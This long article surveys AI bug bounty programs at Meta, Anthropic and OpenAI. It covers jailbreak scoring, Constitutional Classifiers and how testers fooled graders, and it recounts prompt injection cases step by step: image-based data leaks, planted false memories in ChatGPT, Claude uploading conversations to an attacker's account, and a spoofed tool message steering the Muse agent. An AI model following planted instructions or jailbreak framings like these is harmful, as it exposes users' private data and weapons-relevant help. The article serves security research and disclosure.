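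The researcher, zonduu, found this for an invitation-only Meta hacking event in Taiwan, where the target carried a 20 percent bonus. But it was a development environment, and zonduu wrote that the payout "was not what I expected".

### The scope page in 2026

A copy of Meta's scope page from April 15, 2026, lists the Meta AI website as eligible and still includes the sentence on "integral privacy or security issues". It does not mention Llama or Muse. Meta uses the name Muse for its newer models and, since September 2026, for a personal agent. A flaw in a Llama or Muse model could still qualify, because the sentence covers Meta's language models in general.

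Meta's page does not mention jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI said explicitly that it would not pay for the DAN jailbreak. Researchers have to infer whether jailbreaks qualify from Meta's general rule that a report must identify a vulnerability that "creates a security or privacy risk". A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text for the person who wrote it would probably fail that test.

Several older exclusions could also affect AI reports:

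- Meta excludes spam and social engineering, so a report that Meta AI writes convincing scam messages would probably earn nothing.
- It excludes content injection, meaning ways to place misleading content on a page, unless the researcher can clearly demonstrate a significant risk.
- It generally excludes products that it does not own or control. If another company builds a chatbot on Llama and leaks its customers' data, Meta's bounty would not normally cover the leak.

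Meta's minimum reward is $500, but it may pay nothing for extremely low-risk issues. Meta decides how serious a risk is, and it usually pays only the first person to report a flaw.

The program's overall figures give some idea of how many reports fail. Meta published figures for 2021, 2022 and 2024, though those for 2021 and 2022 cover only part of each year. TechRadar's *Meta is spending millions on bug bounties and security tools* gives the figures for 2025.

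| Year | Reports received | Reports rewarded or validated | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 25,000 | More than 800 | More than $2.3 million |
| 2022 | About 10,000 | More than 750 | More than $2 million |
| 2024 | Nearly 10,000 | Nearly 600 | More than $2.3 million |
| 2025 | About 13,000 | Almost 800 | More than $4 million |

In both 2024 and 2025, about 6 percent of reports succeeded. That rate covers all of Meta's products, so it does not show what share of reports about AI succeeded. In its review of 2024, Meta mentioned only "several impactful reports" on its generative AI tools.

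TechRadar also reported that Meta wanted to encourage research "beyond traditional security vulnerabilities". Meta invited research teams to study abuse of its platforms, with help from its engineers. As it had with scraping, Meta chose a particular kind of misuse to pay for and created a separate track for it.

### Up to $300,000 for WhatsApp's private AI system

The largest reward on the April scope page is for WhatsApp Private Processing, a system that uses AI on people's messages in a protected environment on Meta's servers. This environment is supposed to keep the messages hidden even from Meta. Only invited researchers can test it, and Meta gives them setup guides and test materials.

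Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing* lists the maximum rewards by type of flaw. The system handles messages in a virtual machine, an isolated computer that runs in software. Meta offers up to $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine to the physical computer underneath, up to $150,000 for some leaks of user data, and up to $10,000 for a way to keep access to the system over time.

Meta pays less for attacks that only an insider could carry out, with a maximum of $50,000 for a data leak. That is a little odd for a system meant to protect messages from Meta itself, although attacks that anyone on the internet can attempt are usually more dangerous.

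*Looking Back at Our Bug Bounty Program in 2022* (Oren, 2022) had already announced the same $300,000 maximum for flaws that let an attacker run code through Meta's mobile apps, and up to $130,000 for taking over an account. Meta therefore values a break-in to its private AI system about as highly as its most serious conventional flaws, but it does not offer that money for getting the AI to give a bad answer.

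In August 2026 Meta also said that outside researchers could verify the safeguards of Scam Alert through "an expanded bug bounty program" (Meta, 2026). This WhatsApp feature runs a model on the user's phone to warn about likely scam messages, and its safeguards include a promise to process messages on the phone.

### Rewards for attacks on the Muse agent

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, as a personal agent that can shop, book travel and send email for its user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that it runs on Meta's latest generation of models. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud. That machine also stores the data and credentials for any service the user connects, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). An attacker who gains control of the machine could therefore reach that data and those credentials as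 well as the user's chat history.

Researchers tested Muse in a private bounty before the launch, and Meta then added it to the public one. Newman and Zeff reported that Meta would pay up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. This matches the maximum Meta set for account takeovers in 2022. The match makes sense because an attacker who can instruct someone's agent may be able to do much of what they could do with that person's password.

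Meta's April scope page did not mention prompt injection, so a researcher would have had to argue that it was an "integral" security issue. With Muse, Meta listed a payout for it. The rule still depends on harm to a user, so it would not obviously cover someone who persuades their own agent to write forbidden text.

Meta's bounty site also offered $300,000 for an escape from Muse's virtual machine, according to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch*. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported an escape flaw that could have given a Muse user access to sensitive internal databases. UNN, relaying the same report, said that Meta's engineers had found several flaws in the weeks before launch and worked nights and weekends to fix them. An unnamed source at Meta called the result hasty and said that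 many leading engineers thought a major data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account, but it helps explain why Meta would want outsiders to keep looking for flaws.

On September 25 The Information reported that a researcher had used the bounty to report a way into a user's virtual machine, which might hold emails and files. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* explained that the user had to ask Muse to process a link to a malicious page and then select "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. In response, Meta made its warnings clearer.

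Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Meta later said it had miscategorized the flaw and lowered the rating to SEV-3. The extra click is a reasonable argument for a lower rating, but people who use an agent all day may get used to selecting "allow".

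On November 2 Meta published results for the Muse bounty. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reported that researchers had sent more than 630 submissions, 64 of them valid, and that Meta had paid about $1.2 million. That averages nearly $19,000 per valid submission, compared with roughly $5,000 across the whole program in 2025.

A quarter of the money went to one researcher, who received $300,000 for a flaw found about four months before launch. Muse's servers trusted requests with a particular header, a label that a local proxy added when forwarding them. When Meta moved the system, it introduced a second proxy, and outside requests could then carry the header too. The researcher used this to reach access tokens and conversations on Meta employees' test machines. Like the Meta AI bug of 2024, the flaw was a failure to check who was making a request and did not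 involve the model.

Meta also disclosed four smaller rewards, including $90,000 for finding that specially formatted text got past a filter meant to hide one-time passcodes in emails, $50,000 for a flaw in the Android app, and $1,000 for a flaw in the Mac app that required access to the victim's computer.

The other $90,000 reward was for a prompt injection. A malicious web page imitated the messages that Muse receives from its own browsing tool, and Muse then took actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers, programs that screen for attacks, now detect the original technique and 100 variations. eWEEK points out that Meta provided no independent check of that claim and no figure for how often the classifiers block harmless pages. This makes it hard to tell whether Meta has fixed the underlying weakness or can only detect this group of attacks.

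## 2024 to 2026: Anthropic pays invited researchers for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's safety bounty pays for jailbreaks, which OpenAI excluded in 2023 and Meta's rules do not mention. The jailbreaks must be universal, meaning one technique defeats a model's refusals across a whole set of prohibited questions. Anthropic has mostly limited the rewards to researchers it selects. It handles ordinary software flaws through a separate security bounty, which it opened to the public in May 2026.

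### From released models to an unreleased safeguard

The safety bounty began as an invitation-only program on HackerOne for safety issues in models that Anthropic had already released. Little else is known about that stage. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which announced the next stage, gives no start date, rewards or results for the first. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* calls the first stage a "private program", and HackerOne keeps such programs confidential by default.

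On August 8, 2024, Anthropic invited researchers to apply by August 16 to attack a safeguard it had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that many companies' bounties "specifically exclude jailbreaks". He also said it was widely recognized that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent. This helps explain why Anthropic set a high bar, since paying for every jailbreak would have used most of the money to confirm something it already knew.

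According to Axios, a flaw that made a model reveal credit card information once but could not be reproduced would not qualify for Anthropic's bounty. Meta might be more interested in that report if the researcher could show that the card details came from training data.

Anthropic asked people to email it about other safety problems in its current models but mentioned no reward. It said the bounty was in line with the White House commitments, which Meta had also signed. Meta had only added AI systems to its existing bounty, while Anthropic paid for at least one kind of unsafe behavior.

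### How to score a universal jailbreak

OpenAI had argued that model safety issues were not discrete bugs. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by judging a jailbreak on its results. It would count a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". Reviewers can therefore triage a submission with a list of questions, a pass mark and a grader, without having to decide how clever the prompt is or whether it differs enough from DAN.

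Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built all three for the program it announced in August 2024:

1. Anthropic chose ten prohibited questions about CBRN weapons and gave them to the researchers.
2. It had a model without safeguards answer each question several times.
3. A language model turned the key details in those answers into a rubric, a list of points that a useful answer should contain.
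4. When a researcher submitted an answer, another model counted how many of the points it included. The answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

Suppose the rubric for each question has 12 points and the model without safeguards scores 10 on average, so the pass mark is 5. A researcher uses one way of phrasing requests on all ten questions. Seven answers score 5 or more. The eighth scores 4, the ninth scores 2, and the model refuses the tenth question.

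The technique works on seven of ten questions, so it is not universal and earns only part of the $15,000 reward. Anthropic scaled the payment by the number of questions answered but did not publish the scale. A strictly proportional payment would be $10,500. For most of the program, the researcher could try once more after learning which answers had passed. They would not learn the scores, so they wouldn't know that the eighth answer had missed by one point.

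Anthropic cares about the number of questions because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person can't easily tell whether any one answer is right. Sharma and colleagues present a simple model, intended only as an illustration, in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. With ten steps, the attacker would get a detailed answer at every step about 0.6 percent of the time. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult.

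A real attacker could also use a different jailbreak for each question, which a bounty that judges one technique at a time could miss. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by combining each participant's reports. Even then, no participant got more than six of the ten questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

Anthropic has defined a "universal" jailbreak in three ways. Sharma and colleagues define it as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a subject, but Anthropic's summary of the same test counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all ten questions. Anthropic's researchers later described it as one that works on a majority of questions. A technique that gets answers to nine of ten questions would be universal under the first and third definitions but not the second.

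### Constitutional Classifiers and the first test

The unreleased safeguard was called Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

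Anthropic uses Claude to write many sample questions and answers that follow or break these rules. It then translates some of them, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two classifiers on the results. One screens what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. A jailbreak therefore has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's training to refuse.

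About 800 people applied to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude 3 Opus, to grade the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic told the participants how the system was built.

Anthropic estimates that the invited researchers spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for universal jailbreaks. That is the low end of its estimate, and the central figure was 4,720 hours, based on usage logs and the hours that 69 participants reported. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have overstated their hours.

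The participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained passing answers to all ten questions. Nine reports had passing answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes, with nearly $3,000 for answering surveys.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the system had kept sending text for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic learned of this bug because it was paying for harmful output, though it was the kind of discrete, fixable bug that OpenAI wanted its security bounty to find.

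The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. This was an important weakness in the test, because it is easier to block jailbreaks if you also block a large share of harmless questions.

Second, many participants found it easier to fool the grader than the classifiers. Some replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vaguer ones and received general science in reply. Others got the model to write very long answers, which were more likely to mention points on the rubric. Sharma and colleagues judged some high-scoring answers much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. The scores therefore probably exaggerate how much dangerous information the participants obtained, although Sharma and colleagues note that the grader could also miss harmful answers.

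Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Its classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. But people who can adapt to a system are usually harder to stop than automated attacks like these.

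### The public demonstration of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. There was no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

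Anthropic says 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total may leave out people who did not pass it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, and Anthropic judged their techniques differently even though all four had answers to every question:

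- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team and counted as one participant, had a universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp had one that Anthropic called borderline, because he had to supply parts of an answer himself and change the technique substantially for some questions.
- Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish, and Andres Aldana had answers to all eight questions but no single technique that Anthropic considered universal.

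Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, including $25,000 in extra prizes for the two who had not won the advertised ones. The results show that even with a list of questions, someone has to judge how much a prompt can change between questions before it becomes a different technique.

The automatic grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1 percent of all submissions and 10 percent of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that running the grader again would have changed the result for 0.26 percent of all submissions. The company regraded the answers of the two people who had stopped at the last question.

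The public found a universal jailbreak within a week, while the invited researchers had not found one in two months. The two tests differed in other ways, so this doesn't establish that open tests work better. The demonstration covered only chemical weapons, and its grader told people immediately whether an answer had passed, help that a real attacker would not have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could update them after spotting an attack. The result does show that a failed search by 183 people is weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

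### ASL-3 and the bounties of 2025

Anthropic next used the bounty to prepare for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a set of stricter protections in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for developing and releasing more capable models safely. Anthropic expected some future models to need these protections, particularly models that could significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 covers both security and safeguards against misuse, and the bounty tested the safeguards.

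Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The bounty covered only CBRN topics and ran until May 18. Anthropic started with researchers from the previous year's program and also accepted new applications. It said it kept the program invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback.

On May 22 Anthropic moved the participants to a new invitation-only bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. It had been paying researchers to create new attacks, and now it also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public sites, if they revealed information about biological threats. Anthropic wanted to hear about public attacks that might work on its deployed models.

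*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four versions of the system. It does not link the results to particular bounties, but the first two models match those of May 2025. Each test used eight questions. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it passed on at least six, and the last column counts those that passed on all eight.

| Version of the classifiers | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Passed on all eight |
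|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and output | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, with a first check that uses the model's internal signals | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the first version reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only one found for the second version took 100 hours. The final version refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, far less than the 2024 prototype, so its better result did not come from blocking a large share of harmless questions.

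However, there were few jailbreaks to compare. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could partly be luck. Anthropic also changed the bounty between the second and third versions, which makes a direct comparison harder.

Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks than for those that answered fewer questions. It also added 5 percent for each additional answer with at least 75 percent of the detail an unguarded model would give. Under the 2024 rules, researchers had little reason to improve an answer once it had half that detail.

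Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, as practice. It also gave participants free access to a special version of the model instead of credits for its paid service, partly to prevent misuse, because some people seem to have joined for the credits. Cunningham and colleagues did not count anyone whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked.

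### The rules since March 2026

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (March 16, 2026) describes a program with no closing date. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and reviews applications as they arrive. Participants get a free copy of the setup that protects Anthropic's latest and most advanced model to test. The bounty now covers safeguards already in use, although Anthropic still runs occasional tests of unreleased classifiers.

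Anthropic has greatly shortened the list of topics. In August 2024 it named cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the test that followed covered only CBRN weapons. The 2026 program covers only biological threats, so a universal jailbreak for questions about chemical weapons, like the one that won $20,000 in the public demonstration, might not qualify.

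Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to assess how detailed and accurate the answers are. It decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information at its "sole criteria and discretion". The rules do not describe an appeal process.

Every participant must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may say publicly that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, the other participants, the models they tested or any details of the classifiers. They also may not reveal a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever participants submit.

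Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a public form that people outside the program can still use to report a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The page does not mention a reward, so an outsider with a working jailbreak would do better to apply to the program first, if they are willing to sign the agreement.

### Cyber jailbreaks and the Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic's jailbreak programs began covering cybersecurity again in July 2026, after a dispute with the US government. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had restrictions on help with cyberattacks. Jacobs reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that researchers at Amazon found a way around these restrictions. The government then restricted foreign access to both models, and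 Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 at the start of July with a new safeguard that it said stopped the technique about 99 percent of the time. It also launched a HackerOne program where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 for the company to review.

Chema Alonso, a Spanish security writer, describes the program as a bug bounty in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026). He contrasts it with OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT, which still excluded jailbreaks. He gives no reward amounts, so it is unclear how much Anthropic pays or whether it pays for every valid report.

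Anthropic does not judge these reports only by counting answers. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, it drafted a scale for the severity of a cyber jailbreak. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that they could not do before.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks it works for. Alonso distinguishes a technique that works for one prompt from one that works for everything the user asks afterwards.
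- **Ease of weaponization:** how easily someone could turn it into a reliable tool that others can use without expertise.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find it, or whether they already know it.

How a jailbreak rates on the first criterion depends on when someone reports it. As IT Brief New Zealand explained, a model that found a software flaw before anyone knew about it would have given an attacker a major advantage. Once ordinary scanners can find that flaw, Anthropic would count no gain, so the same prompt and answer could go from severe to trivial within a month.

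This scale suits cybersecurity better than a fixed list of questions would, because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing and can be hard to tell apart. In the Fable 5 case, the model refused when the researchers asked it to review code with known flaws, but complied when they asked it to "fix" the code. After a few more requests, it also wrote scripts to test the flaws, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*.

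Katie Moussouris, who had criticized OpenAI's confidentiality rule in 2023, said this was not a jailbreak. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that a model that refuses to help them makes software less safe. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

### What Anthropic gains and loses by keeping the program closed

Confidentiality is easier to justify for these jailbreaks than for most software flaws. A company can usually fix a software flaw and then let the researcher publish it. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons may still work in a slightly different form after the company blocks the original, and it may work on other companies' models. Even the list of questions could help someone who wants to cause harm, because it shows which information Anthropic considers most dangerous.

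Invitations also give Anthropic some control over who attempts jailbreaks. It can screen applicants for ethics, authorize them to ask questions that would normally look like an attack, and keep the number of reports low enough to answer. Still, its 2024 screening relied on a language model to grade what applicants wrote about themselves, and someone with bad intentions could probably have passed.

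The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the results. When Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, participants who disagree can't publish their evidence. They also can't warn another company whose model has the same weakness unless Anthropic agrees. A similar problem arose outside the bounty, with the report behind the Fable 5 restrictions. Moussouris said she was the only outside expert to have read it. She and the government disagreed about whether there had been a jailbreak, and hardly anyone else could check the evidence.

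A closed group may also miss jailbreaks. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, using considerable effort and automated tools. Without that footnote, a reader would reasonably have concluded that the system was much stronger than it was.

Anthropic also deserves credit for choosing to publish the footnote. It has disclosed successful jailbreaks, the bug that let text through after a warning, and the flaws in its grader. It has also let government institutes in Britain and the United States test versions of the classifiers. These disclosures make its account more credible, but they depend on its willingness to make them. Anthropic could reduce that dependence fairly easily by letting participants publish jailbreaks that no longer work, after an agreed delay.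 It could also let an independent body check the grading without making the questions public.

In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to open the program more broadly. It has since held the public demonstration, created the unpaid reporting form and launched the cyber program, but researchers still need an invitation to earn the $35,000 for a biology jailbreak.

Opening the program would not expose every failure of the safeguards. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that for 11 months Anthropic's biology classifiers had not run on exchanges with contractors, a gap Anthropic had disclosed itself. Bounty participants could not have found this gap, however many Anthropic invited, because they were testing a copy of the model with the classifiers switched on.

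## 2024 to early 2026: Prompt injection reports that tested the exclusions

OpenAI and Anthropic both separate security flaws from model problems, so reviewers must decide which a report describes. Prompt injection is hard to classify because it can be both. Following an attacker's planted instructions is a model problem, but it may also expose the victim's files or conversations to the attacker, which is a security flaw.

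Between 2023 and early 2026, reviewers rejected several prompt injection reports, and the companies later reversed some of those decisions. Much of the public record comes from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who describes his reports, and often the companies' replies, on his blog Embrace The Red.

### How an image can leak a conversation

Rehberger's early attacks on ChatGPT used images to extract data. ChatGPT can show images from other websites in its answers. To load an image, the user's browser or app requests it from an address the model wrote. If planted text gets the model to add the user's data to that address, the website's owner can read the data in the server's records. In the hotel example, Concierge could leak a guest's booking this way even without access to email.

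Rehberger reported the technique to OpenAI in early April 2023, around the time the bounty opened. In November he showed that a custom chatbot built on ChatGPT could play tic-tac-toe with a user while sending the conversation to an outside server. He reported that chatbot on November 13. Two days later a reviewer closed the report as "Not Applicable", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*. Rehberger said he got no answer to two follow-up questions, so he published his findings.

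In December 2023 OpenAI added a check to ChatGPT's website that decides whether an image address is safe to load. Rehberger tested the check and, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called it a step in the right direction. He could still leak text one character at a time, using a separate image for each, but only nine of the 36 letters and digits he tried got through. The iPhone app did not have the check.

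The check did not make the model better at ignoring planted instructions, but OpenAI's engineers could build it with ordinary code. The leak was therefore closer to a "discrete" bug than its cause would suggest.

### False memories in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, which stores facts about a user and brings them into later chats. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger showed that an attacker could add false memories or delete real ones by planting text in a Google document, an uploaded image or a web page. The web page attack worked only some of the time, apparently because OpenAI had already added some protection there. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice, but users had to notice and open it to learn what had changed.

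Rehberger reported this in May 2024, and a reviewer closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue". Rehberger objected that the attack damaged the integrity of information in the user's profile and affected every later conversation.

He had a good argument. If a planted memory gives ChatGPT a false phone number for the user's bank, the user could ask for the number weeks later and call a scammer. The model's wrong answer would harm the user, but it would be wrong because a stranger had edited the user's account.

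But Rehberger had not shown that anyone could steal data, and a victim would still have to trust the false answer. OpenAI made an exception for a "directly verifiable security impact" but did not specify whether a change to stored information was enough.

In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report, combining false memories with the image leak. OpenAI had released a Mac app with the same weakness as the iPhone app. A malicious web page could plant a memory that told ChatGPT to send the user's messages to the attacker, and the memory stayed active in every new chat. Rehberger's demonstration sent "a verbatim copy of all user input and ChatGPT output" to his server, according to Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024).

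OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024. Rehberger gives the dates in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* and does not mention a reward for either report. He also points out that the fix stopped only the leak. A website could still plant memories, which was the problem he had reported in May.

### The same report judged by cause and by effect

The June report shows how much depends on where a reviewer starts.

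A reviewer who starts with the cause would see that ChatGPT followed instructions on a web page. The text of the page became part of the model's prompt, and the image address was part of its response. OpenAI excludes issues with the content of prompts and responses, so the reviewer would close the report and send Rehberger to the feedback form.

If the reviewer starts with the effect, the report describes an attacker receiving private conversations from someone else's account. OpenAI can verify this by repeating the attack on a test account and comparing the chat with what arrives at the server. The flaw affects ChatGPT, which the bounty covers, and engineers can fix the leak by adding the missing check to the Mac app. The reviewer would then accept the report and move on to its severity.

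OpenAI's wording supports the second approach. The exception is meant for reports that involve prompts and responses, so a reviewer who rejects every such report would never apply it. OpenAI's handling of the two memory reports fits this reading, since it fixed the problem only after Rehberger demonstrated theft. But OpenAI has not published its reasoning, and it may have acted on the June report because it already knew about the image leak.

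Judging reports by their effect can also delay fixes, because a researcher who finds a way to plant instructions has to demonstrate a complete theft before the report counts. In December 2024 the security company Tenable found another way to plant and steal ChatGPT memories, through ChatGPT's search feature. An attacker could hide instructions in the comments on a popular website and wait for someone to ask ChatGPT for a summary.

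Tenable also had trouble reaching the right people. It asked for a security contact and got an automatic reply referring it to Bugcrowd. A week later OpenAI asked about Tenable's support ticket, and Tenable had to explain that it was reporting a security issue. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*.

OpenAI did fix a related problem that Tenable reported in April 2025. An attacker could write a link that opened ChatGPT and immediately submitted the attacker's prompt in the victim's account. As with the image leak, OpenAI changed the software around the model. It improved its check on addresses and added protection against automatic submission, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*.

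### Claude's file interface

Rehberger had a similar dispute with Anthropic in October 2025. Claude can run code in a sandbox, and Anthropic had begun to let that code connect to the internet. By default, the code could reach only a short list of approved sites, mostly sources of software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API, which customers can use to upload files to their accounts.

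In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger explains how an attacker could exploit this. The victim asks Claude to summarize a document that contains planted instructions. Following these instructions, Claude saves the victim's last conversation to a file and uses the attacker's API key to upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. An attacker could steal several files this way, each up to 30 megabytes.

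The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions repeatedly until he made them look less suspicious. Claude's training therefore gave some protection, though not enough to stop someone who kept trying.

Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on October 25. An hour later a reviewer closed the report as "explicitly out of scope," calling the flaw a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing that safety protects people from accidents and security protects them from adversaries.

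His distinction does not quite match how the companies divide their programs. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get weapons instructions is also an adversary, but Anthropic handles such jailbreaks in its safety bounty. A more useful test is whether the attacker gains access to something that belongs to someone else. Here the attacker gets the victim's conversation, so the report belongs in a security bounty.

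After Rehberger published his account, Anthropic confirmed on October 30 that data exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope and that the reviewer should not have closed the report. It blamed a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* gives the same sequence of events. Anthropic's public rules date only from May 2026, so they can't show why the reviewer misread the older ones.

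Anthropic accepted the report but did not fix the problem quickly. Rehberger suggested that Anthropic could limit the sandbox to the user's own account, which would block the upload regardless of what the model did. In its documentation, Anthropic instead told users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Claude enables data leak via prompt* reported that Anthropic knew of the risk and expected users to be vigilant.

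In January 2026, more than eleven weeks after Rehberger's report, the security company PromptArmor used the same route against Claude Cowork, a new Anthropic product that works with files on a user's computer. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) explained that Anthropic's API was still on the list of approved sites. PromptArmor objected in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Anthropic was telling users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organize their desktops. Two days after Willison's post, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic was updating Cowork to restrict its file access.

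Rehberger does not mention a reward for the October report. Even a report that is in scope can go unpaid. In July 2026 Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) described an attack in which Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by having it follow links one letter at a time. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid nothing, saying it had already found it internally.

### OpenAI's log viewer

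A November 2025 report to OpenAI involved the same image leak in a product for developers. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can read their applications' past conversations in a log viewer on OpenAI's website. PromptArmor found that the viewer loaded images from any address in a model's answer.

To demonstrate the problem, PromptArmor built a mock tool for banks to check the identity of new customers. The tool combined a customer's passport and financial details with information from the internet, and one of the online sources contained planted instructions. The model produced an answer with a malicious image, but the tool blocked the answer as suspicious and marked it for review. When a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer to investigate, the viewer loaded the image, which sent the customer's data to the attacker.

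The data could therefore have leaked even if the bank's developers had made no mistakes. OpenAI could fix the flaw by changing how the viewer handles images, so the report arguably qualified even if a reviewer accepted only discrete bugs.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on November 17. It then supplied steps for repeating the attack and answered three rounds of questions, but on December 4 a reviewer closed the report as not applicable. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, Bugcrowd had handled the report and OpenAI had never seen it. OpenAI read the published article, confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on January 22, 2026, with a fix under way. PromptArmor does not mention a reward.

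PromptArmor was fairly sympathetic to the reviewers, writing that prompt injection is often difficult to classify under existing lists of vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd had added categories for language models to its own list two years earlier, but reviewers can't tell from a category whether OpenAI or the company that built the application is responsible for a particular leak.

### Claude Desktop extensions

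Anthropic gave a different reason for rejecting a report about Claude Desktop, its app for personal computers. Users can install extensions that connect Claude to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI products to outside tools and data. The extensions run without a sandbox, so some can read any file or run commands on the computer.

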